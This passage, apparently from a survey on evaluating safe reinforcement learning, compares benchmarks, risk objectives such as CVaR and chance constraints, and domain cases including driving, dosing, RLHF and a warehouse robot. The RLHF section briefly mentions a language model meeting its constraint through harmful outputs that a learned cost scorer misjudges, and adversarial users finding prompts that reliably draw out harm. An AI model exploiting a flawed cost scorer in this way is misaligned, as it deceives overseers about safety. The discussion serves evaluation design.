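The scores can still mislead. Suppose two methods have costs of 10 and 30, and costs are rescaled from 0 to 1 using the lowest and highest in the comparison. If the highest cost is 50, the gap between the two methods is 0.5. Adding a method with a cost of 1,010 shrinks the gap to 0.02, and the method with the higher reward may then rank above the safer one. Ramanujam and colleagues warn that rescaling can favour high-reward methods in this way.

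A bigger limitation is that C is still an average. Among our three policies, B beats A on both reward and average cost, so A would not be Pareto-efficient and would drop out before scoring, even though it is the best policy under two of the five conditions. Reporting several scores solves this problem only if they include the one the reader needs.

Where possible, other suites could also copy SafeOR-Gym's comparison of methods with the best achievable safe reward. Most of its tasks are deterministic planning problems, so an ordinary optimisation solver can find the highest reward that satisfies every constraint. Ramanujam and colleagues count a task as solved to "reasonable optimality" if a method comes within 35% of that reward with a cost below 25. By this standard, no method solved the blending task or either of the two production-scheduling tasks, although a ranking would still have placed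 one method first on each.

Another limit of rescoring, whichever scores are used, is that it compares finished policies rather than the methods that produced them. Limiting average cost doesn't specifically discourage rare, long violations like B's, so a poor CVaR doesn't show that the learning algorithm is weak. The same algorithm might do well with a tail constraint. To compare methods on an objective, researchers have to train them for it where possible. That multiplies the computing time, and even CRAX, which is fast, needed two weeks for one objective.

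If a benchmark has several scores, researchers can also emphasise whichever one their method wins. The benchmark should therefore specify the scores in advance and require researchers to report all of them. Readers then have to choose between the scores, but someone has to do so anyway. Wachi and colleagues say the formulation should depend on the level of safety the problem requires, and Ray and colleagues accept that different comparison rules suit different situations.

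### What the logs cannot supply

Some objectives need more than another calculation on existing data:

- **Rare events.** A log of 128 episodes will almost certainly miss a collision that happens once in 10,000.
- **Irreversible mistakes.** If the simulator resets after every episode, the log can't show what a fallen robot would have lost by staying down.
- **Unlisted harms.** If the simulator contains no lamp, nobody can find out later whether the robot would have pulled it over. If it does contain a lamp, researchers can add a score for it afterwards, but only if they saved the lamp's position as well as the costs.

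Logs also can't correct for unequal prior knowledge, such as a dynamics model that only some methods had.

If every episode has the same cost, the average, CVaR and maximum are identical, so the environment can't distinguish a method that controls the average from one that controls the tail or the worst case. It can still distinguish these methods from one that avoids all violations, because a constant cost of 24 meets a limit of 25 on all three measures but includes unsafe steps.

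The same is nearly true of the average and CVaR when costs vary only slightly. Let C be the cost of an episode, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let I be 1 in the worst fraction ε of episodes and 0 in the rest. Then

CVaR − μ = Cov(C, I)/ε ≤ σ√(ε(1 − ε))/ε = σ√((1 − ε)/ε).

The inequality holds because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. For the worst 10% of episodes, CVaR is at most 3σ above the average. B reaches this bound because its standard deviation is 60, and 20 + 3 × 60 = 200. If σ is 1, the average and CVaR differ by at most 3. The maximum has no such bound, since one terrible episode in a million hardly changes σ.

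Ramanujam and colleagues report that costs generally varied little between test episodes in SafeOR-Gym's deterministic environments, so CVaR scores would add little there. When they added random machine failures to the maintenance task, most methods performed much as before, and only some had noticeably more variable results. Adding randomness therefore doesn't guarantee that an environment will separate the objectives. A designer can check by measuring the spread of episode costs, preferably over more than the ten test episodes used in this study.

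### One robot, two rankings

Even with one agreed objective, a ranking might not carry over to another environment. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested this in *Can we hop in general?*, using ordinary reinforcement learning with no safety constraint. They propose, as a minimum requirement for a benchmark, that an algorithm that does well on it should also do well on other environments with similar objectives.

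They chose two widely used versions of Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. One is from OpenAI Gym and the other from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both run on the same physics simulator, but they differ in some details:

| | Gym | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Body | four main parts | an extra link and joint in the torso |
| Reward | bonuses for staying upright and moving forward, minus a small charge for effort | between 0 and 1 at each step |
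| After a fall | the episode ends | the episode continues, with no reward while the robot is down |

With 30 seeds, SAC, which learns without a model of the environment, solved the Gym version but struggled with the DeepMind version. Two model-based methods, MBPO and ALM, matched or beat SAC on the Gym version but earned no reward on the DeepMind version. Someone who tested only on the Gym version could have concluded that a learned model helps or at least does no harm, while someone who tested only on the DeepMind version would have concluded that it hurts. Neither conclusion would be safe in general, since another model-based method, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind version.

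Voelcker and colleagues suspected that the treatment of falls might explain the difference, so they also ran the Gym version without ending episodes early. MBPO did worse, but SAC and ALM earned about as much as before. The treatment of falls therefore can't be the main explanation for all three methods.

Whether a fall ends the episode seemed to matter for DIAYN, a method that learns a variety of behaviours without any reward. The original DIAYN paper used a version of the environment that ends the episode after a fall, and the robot learned several ways of moving. On the DeepMind version, which doesn't, the robot moved straight into various fixed poses and stayed there. DIAYN trains the robot to produce behaviours that are easy to tell apart, and lying on the floor in different positions achieves that easily if falling doesn't end the episode.

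None of the four methods in this study had a constraint to satisfy, so the study doesn't show that rankings of safe methods are equally fragile. But there is little reason to expect those rankings to be more stable, because safe methods use the same kinds of learner and must also handle a cost signal. Safety-Gymnasium's hopping task uses yet another adaptation of this robot. FOCOPS won there under the 10% limit, but that result covers one objective on one version of Hopper, and further tests would be needed to show whether it holds on other versions.

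## Choosing environments and methods by domain and type of risk

With no single ranking to rely on, an engineer can start from the harm to be avoided. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) offers a vocabulary for describing that harm. It reviews 72 papers from 2017 to 2022 and identifies 178 *risk factors*, which are dangerous or undesirable features of the test environments, and describes each by seven attributes.

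| Attribute | What it describes | Number of risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Source | what causes the harm | the environment 151, another agent or person 16, the agent itself 11 |
| Target | what the harm mainly affects | the agent 148, the environment 20, other agents or people 10 |
| Severity | the worst outcome in real life | none 67, low 29, medium 45, high 15, fatal 22 |
| Uncertainty | whether enough knowledge would remove the risk | yes 90, no 88 |
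| Interference | whether the agent can still reach its goal | without loss 57, with some loss 74, not at all 47 |
| Frequency | how likely the harm is once the agent takes a triggering action | certain 112, 50% or more 15, 25–50% 3, 10–25% 9, 1–10% 4, below 1% none, unknown 35 |
| Timing | when the harm appears | at once 127, later 51 |

The 112 "certain" harms don't happen in every episode. For example, a robot may incur a cost every time it enters a hazard zone, but it can learn to stay out.

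No factor had a known probability below 1%, and even a 1% event is not rare if the agent takes the risk hundreds of times in an episode, so these experiments provide little evidence about accidents that happen once in a thousand episodes.

Most of the factors, 148, mainly threaten the agent itself, and only ten mainly affect other agents or people. The difference matters when a designer writes the cost function. A cleaning robot may damage itself more by hitting a wall than by hitting a toddler, so a cost function based on damage to the robot would penalize hitting the wall more.

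Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also counted the papers that used each type of method in each domain. A paper can appear in several columns. "Toy problems" are small test cases such as grid worlds.

| Type of method | Toy problems | Engineering | Computer science | Economics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained optimisation | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum of return and risk | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
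| Exponential utility | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other optimisation criteria | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploration guided by risk | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Advice from a teacher | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent asks a teacher for help | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other teacher-based methods | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Initial knowledge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A method can be common in a domain without being well suited to it. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues give this warning about toy problems, where researchers may just be trying out their techniques. They also consider the samples for economics and medicine too small to reveal a pattern. The same caution seems reasonable for engineering, where constrained methods may be common partly because the popular suites output a cost signal. Evidence on whether methods transfer between domains is also limited, since 58 of the 72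 papers had experiments in only one domain.

### Driving

The main harm in driving is a collision, which can kill someone, and no number of safe trips makes up for it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, argue that a driving agent must keep its cost as close to zero as possible, and that older code libraries with non-zero cost budgets don't suit driving. An almost-sure limit would express this goal. In traffic that the car can't fully predict, a chance constraint with a very small tolerance is more realistic, though this is an inference.

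Zhang and colleagues compared five methods in MetaDrive, a simulator in which a car follows a route through traffic. The cost is 1 on each step when the car collides or leaves the road. They doubled the usual traffic density and trained each method with five seeds.

| Method | Trips completed | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | 78% | 14.2 |
| Lagrangian | 74% | 9.2 |
| Safety layer | 73% | 12.9 |
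| EPO | 73% | 4.3 |
| FAC | 68% | 3.3 |

Recovery RL trains a second policy that takes over when the predicted risk is too high. Zhang and colleagues' EPO applies a fixed penalty to any predicted cost above the limit. With the usual budget of 25, all five methods would pass, and Recovery RL would rank first despite having the highest cost, but none would pass with a budget of zero. FAC had the lowest cost here, although it did poorly on safety in GUARD.

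These averages don't show how the unsafe steps were spread over the trips, but more recent results from MetaDrive include the share of episodes that exceeded the cost budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 25. It exceeded the budget in 18% of episodes on the easy setting, 33% on the medium one and 39% on the hard one. In each setting, about four-fifths of those episodes had a cost of more than 100, which is four times the budget.

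Tetteh and Fleming also added a reward bonus from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. On the hard setting, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 32% to 19%, but on the easy setting it rose from 14% to 33%. Some of the improvement on the hard setting may have come from the agent driving less, since 29% of episodes there with the bonus had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5% without it.

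Their experiments with a simulated racing car show the same problem more clearly. In 1,000 test episodes, no policy completed even one of the route's seven stages, and safety cost rose almost in proportion to the distance travelled. A driving benchmark should therefore report collisions per kilometre and the share of trips completed without a collision, because otherwise a parked car could get a perfect safety score.

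The choice of test roads can also make results misleading. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reported that an earlier version of the method reduced the share of very costly episodes from 41% to 26% on the medium setting. It described the test roads as new to the agent, and the number of scenarios had been raised from 100 to 10,000 to prevent overlap with training. Tetteh and Fleming's later paper states that every test seed maps to a scenario in the training pool, and it reports no improvement on the medium setting. Different seed numbers don't guarantee different roads in MetaDrive, so researchers who use it should compare the road layouts.

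### Operations research

In operations research, a violation might mean overloading a power line, missing a maintenance date or selling fuel of the wrong quality. The right safety objective depends on the type of violation. The harm from late deliveries often accumulates, so a limit on the average suits them, while a power line that burns out when overloaded needs a limit at every step. SafeOR-Gym combines the violations in each task into one cost and limits its average to 25.

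The results for its nine environments, counted here from the figures that Ramanujam and colleagues published, vary enormously.

| Environment | What the agent decides | Methods within budget, out of 8 | Lowest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | how much to order along a supply chain | 8 | 0 |
| Grid storage | when to charge batteries and run generators | 6 | 0.02 |
| Unit commitment | which generators to switch on | 5 | 0 |
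| Grid expansion | where to build generators | 4 | 0 |
| Maintenance | when to service compressors | 1 | 19.9 |
| Resource-task network | how much to process in each batch | 0 | 71 |
| State-task network | the same, with a choice of equipment | 0 | 71 |
| Blending | how to mix raw materials | 0 | 180 |
| Air separation | how much liquid gas to produce each hour | 0 | 11,748 |

In the inventory task, every method had zero cost, but rewards ranged from −14,387 to 7,599. The task therefore tests how well a method learns to run a supply chain but shows almost nothing about how it handles constraints.

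TRPO-Lagrangian's operating bill was only 11% above the best possible in the unit-commitment task, but 76% higher than CRPO's in a version with several connected locations, where both methods kept the constraint cost within budget. SAC-Lagrangian earned the highest reward on grid storage with almost no constraint cost, but its constraint cost on maintenance was over 11,000. Its production bill on maintenance was very low, probably because the reward includes only the plant's spending, while the penalty for failing to supply customers is part of the constraint cost.

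A budget of 25 also means different things in different tasks. In the batch-scheduling tasks, much of the cost is a count of violations. In the air-separation task, the cost grows with the amount of product that overflows the tanks or fails to reach customers. Measuring that product in different units would therefore change which methods stay within the budget.

Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures on blending and batch scheduling to the structure of the problems. A small change in an action can make a whole schedule infeasible, so gradual improvement is difficult. An engineer with an accurate model and enough computing time should therefore try a conventional solver first, because it can satisfy every constraint exactly. Reinforcement learning is more useful when demand is uncertain or decisions have to be fast, but SafeOR-Gym mostly doesn't test those conditions.

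### Finance

The harm in finance is losing money, which is already in the reward, so there may be no need for a separate cost function. This could explain why Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found no economics paper that used constrained optimisation. Five of the seven economics risk factors in their mapping were random changes of state, such as price movements.

They classify potential losses in portfolio experiments as medium severity and the bankruptcy of a business as high. These harms call for different objectives, though this is again an inference. CVaR of the return suits an investor who wants to limit losses in bad years, while a chance constraint on ruin suits a firm that can't keep trading once its capital is gone.

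Expected return can mislead because gains and losses compound. Suppose a fund either gains 60% or loses 50% each year, with equal probability. Its average yearly return is 5%, but one good year and one bad year turn 100 dollars into 80.

The environments in the mapping are mostly portfolio-balancing and trading experiments. A useful test should use separate years for training and testing, and include crashes more severe than those in the training data. Price history is a single sequence of events, so replaying it many times doesn't provide independent tests of a rare loss. If the agent's trades are large enough to move prices, the simulator has to model that effect.

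### Medical dosing

Averages are even less suitable for medical dosing. A patient whose blood sugar is dangerously low half the time and too high the other half can have a healthy average, and good results for one patient don't make up for an overdose in another.

The mapping contains very little published evidence. Only one entry in the table of methods, a weighted sum of return and risk, comes from medicine, and both medical risk factors concern variation in reward over time. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues list drug administration among the medical experiments and medicine among the domains where the worst outcome is death.

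Drug dosing probably needs several safety objectives at once. A per-step limit can cap each dose, and a limit on the total can cover a drug that builds up in the body. A chance constraint can limit the probability of dangerous reactions. Reporting results for each patient group can reveal a policy that harms everyone with weak kidneys, which an average over all patients can hide.

The environment should therefore include delayed effects, imperfect measurements and patients who respond differently to the same treatment. An agent can't explore freely on patients, so suitable candidates are offline methods that learn from medical records and robust methods trained on a range of simulated patients. But records contain few examples of doses that doctors avoid, and an offline method can badly misestimate the cost of actions that are rare in its data, as CPQ did in DSRL. A good score in simulation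 would justify further testing under medical supervision, but it wouldn't be enough to justify using the method on patients.

### Fine-tuning language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023 to separate helpfulness from harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives its objective as

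maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

where x is a prompt, y is the model's response, r is a score for helpfulness, c is a score for harmfulness and d is the cost budget. The method works in three steps:

1. People compare responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness.
2. One neural network learns r from the helpfulness comparisons, and another learns c from the harmfulness comparisons.
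3. PPO trains the language model with an adjustable multiplier on c, as in PPO-Lagrangian, and with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

For language models, the environment is a set of prompts and two learned scores. In a robot simulator, the code determines whether a collision occurred, but here the cost is an estimate that can be wrong. A language model could meet the constraint by producing harmful responses that the cost network wrongly scores as safe. The final test should therefore use judges and prompts that were not used in training.

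*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. A simple calculation shows what such a guarantee requires. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then with 95% confidence the true average is at most

ĉ + √(ln 20 / 2n),

where ĉ is the average over n independent test responses. Suppose the budget is 0.02 and ĉ is 0.01. With 10,000 responses the upper limit is 0.022, so the model fails. With 20,000 it is 0.019, and the model passes. Even then, the guarantee covers only the harm that the cost network can detect.

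Other work addresses the tail. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues that a limit on expected cost is often inadequate when rare, severe harm matters. It instead requires the new model's costs to be *stochastically smaller* than those of a reference model, which means that for every level k,

P(cost of new model > k) ≤ P(cost of reference model > k).

If a model satisfies this condition, its average risk, CVaR and other spectral risks are no higher than the reference's. However, the model could be just as harmful as the reference, so how strict the condition is depends on how safe the reference is.

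*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses CVaR and reports better results than standard RLHF, but slightly worse perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this type of objective as an average over the worst fraction of responses to each prompt. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward and cost while the model generates its response, which suits developers who don't want to retrain the model.

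It matters whether we take the tail within each prompt or across prompts. Suppose a harmful response has a cost of 1, and there are 1,000 test prompts. The first model gives a harmful response 2% of the time to every prompt. The second always gives one to the same 20 prompts and never to the others. Both have an average cost of 0.02. If we compute CVaR over the worst 10% of responses to each prompt and then average across prompts, the first model scores 0.2 and the second 0.02, so the second looks ten times safer. But anyone who learns the 20 bad prompts can get a harmful response from the second model every time.

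The average result may be a fair measure of safety for ordinary users who send varied prompts. When some users are looking for harmful responses, a benchmark should search for prompts that produce them, repeat each prompt many times, and report the worst results as well as the average.

### From the harm to the benchmark

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recommend profiling the risks before designing an experiment. They admit they have no sound methodology for this yet, but suggest eleven questions, such as which situations the agent should avoid at all costs, whether its sensors are accurate and whether it can change its environment. The answers help to produce a list of harms, and the procedure below matches each harm to an objective, an environment and a method.

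| Question about the harm | What follows from the answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does it add up? | If so, limit average cost. If not, limit each episode or step. | Inference from what an average measures |
| Can anyone undo it? | If not, forbid it or cap its probability. Include states from which the agent can't recover, and don't give free resets. | Inference, supported by the work on safe exploration |
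| How rare is it? | For an event with probability p, plan about 3/p test episodes. If severity varies, report CVaR too. | The number follows from probability theory; the choice of CVaR is an inference |
| Who bears it? | If other people do, measure harm to them separately, and don't let reward offset it. | Inference; the mapping shows that few experiments cover such harms |
| Does training happen in the real world? | If so, count training violations and supply prior knowledge of what is unsafe. | Sourced: the work on shielding explains why some model of unsafe actions is unavoidable |
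| Is there an accurate model? | If so, consider a shield, a planner or a solver, and give every method the same model. | Sourced: shielded drones and SafeOR-Gym's solver results; the advice on fairness is an inference |

The designer should answer the questions separately for each harm. Combining scuffs and injuries into one cost would treat some number of scuffs as equal to an injury, so a method could stay within budget by trading one for the other.

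The answers also narrow the choice of methods. Lagrangian methods, FOCOPS and P3O are sensible candidates for average cost. Sauté RL and UCP suit a budget for each episode, and UCP also controlled tail risk well in its own tests. A per-step limit calls for a shield or a barrier function if a model is available. If the agent can learn only from recorded data, copying the safe episodes is a strong baseline. For harms nobody has listed, a penalty on side effects may help, but the designer has to test it on harms not used to tune it. These shortlists are based on results from particular suites, so the engineer still has to compare the candidates on the task.

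Before that comparison, two quick checks can reveal a poor environment. An agent that ignores cost should exceed the budget, but plain PPO stays within it in some of CRAX's settings. An agent that does nothing should score badly on the task.

### A warehouse robot

Suppose a company wants a robot to move pallets in a warehouse where people also work. The robot may use at most 6 kWh per eight-hour shift on average, and its contact with people is strictly limited. All the figures in this example are invented.

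Energy use adds up, and the owner pays for it, so a limit on the average fits. If the robot could run out of charge and block an aisle, it would also need a limit for each shift. Contact with a person is different in every respect: it can cause permanent injury, it should be very rare, and the worker bears the harm. The problem becomes

maximise the expected number of pallets moved per shift, subject to

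E[energy used per shift] ≤ 6 kWh and

P(the moving robot touches a person during a shift) ≤ 1 in 100,000.

Nobody can guarantee a probability of zero if a worker might run out from behind a shelf. With ten robots working three shifts a day, this tolerance allows about one contact every nine years. Benchmark results can't show whether that rate is acceptable, so the company, its workers and the safety regulator have to decide.

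**The shield.** The company knows how its robot brakes, so it can build a shield. Let v be the robot's speed, a its braking rate, t its reaction time and w the fastest walking speed that the shield allows for. The robot needs a distance of at least

w(t + v/a) + vt + v²/2a

to stop before a person walking towards it arrives. The first term is how far the person walks in that time, and the other two are how far the robot travels. With w = 1.6 m/s, t = 0.2 s and a = 2 m/s², a robot moving at 2 m/s needs 3.3 m. If a heavy load halves the braking rate, it needs 5.9 m. The shield blocks any action that would leave less than this distance to the nearest person or blind corner. Someone running can still defeat it, which is one reason for keeping the chance constraint.

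**The environment.** The simulator should include:

- loads and floors that change how quickly the robot can stop;
- blind corners, sensor delays and people whom the sensors miss;
- workers who stop suddenly, step backwards or run, in patterns based on observations of the warehouse;
- an energy model that covers braking and accelerating again;
- separate records of energy, contact and impact speed at every step;
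- a harm that only the evaluator measures, such as pallets left in front of a fire exit.

GUARD's moving ghosts could help with early development, but they always approach the robot, unlike warehouse workers. The company would need its own simulator for the final comparison.

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are reasonable candidates for meeting the energy limit, while the shield handles contact. The company should also test a planner that uses the known braking and energy models, a simple hand-written controller, and PPO without an energy constraint. All of these methods should use the same shield. PPO should learn from the actions it proposed, because Krasowski and colleagues got poor results when they trained it on the shield's replacement actions. The energy measurement should still come from what the robot actually did, since each shield intervention makes the robot brake and speed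 up again.

**The measures.** The company should report these for each trained policy, as well as the average over seeds:

| Measure | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Share of shifts with contact, with an upper confidence limit | rejects policies that may exceed the tolerance |
| Contacts per encounter, and impact speed | shows how well the robot reacts and how serious its failures are |
| Average energy per shift | rejects policies over 6 kWh |
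| Pallets moved per shift | ranks the remaining policies |
| Share of steps on which the shield intervenes | shows how much the policy depends on the shield |
| Contacts in simulation with the shield off | shows what would happen if the shield failed |
| Results for each load and type of floor | reveals conditions that an average would hide |
| Contacts and near misses during any training on the real robot | counts harm that the final policy's score leaves out |

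To show with 95% confidence that the contact rate is below 1 in 100,000 shifts, the company needs about 300,000 simulated shifts without a contact. If each shift has 200 ten-second encounters, the company can instead simulate only those 60 million encounters, which cuts the simulated time to about one-fourteenth. This works only if contacts never happen outside those encounters and the simulated workers behave like the real ones.

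Collecting that evidence in the real warehouse would take 27 years, since it requires 300,000 robot-shifts and the company runs 30 a day. The company can instead measure each robot's braking distance, check how often people move faster than 1.6 m/s, and count how often someone comes closer than the shield's minimum distance. If any of these is worse than the simulator assumed, the estimated contact rate no longer holds, and the robots should slow down until the company has corrected the model and repeated the test.
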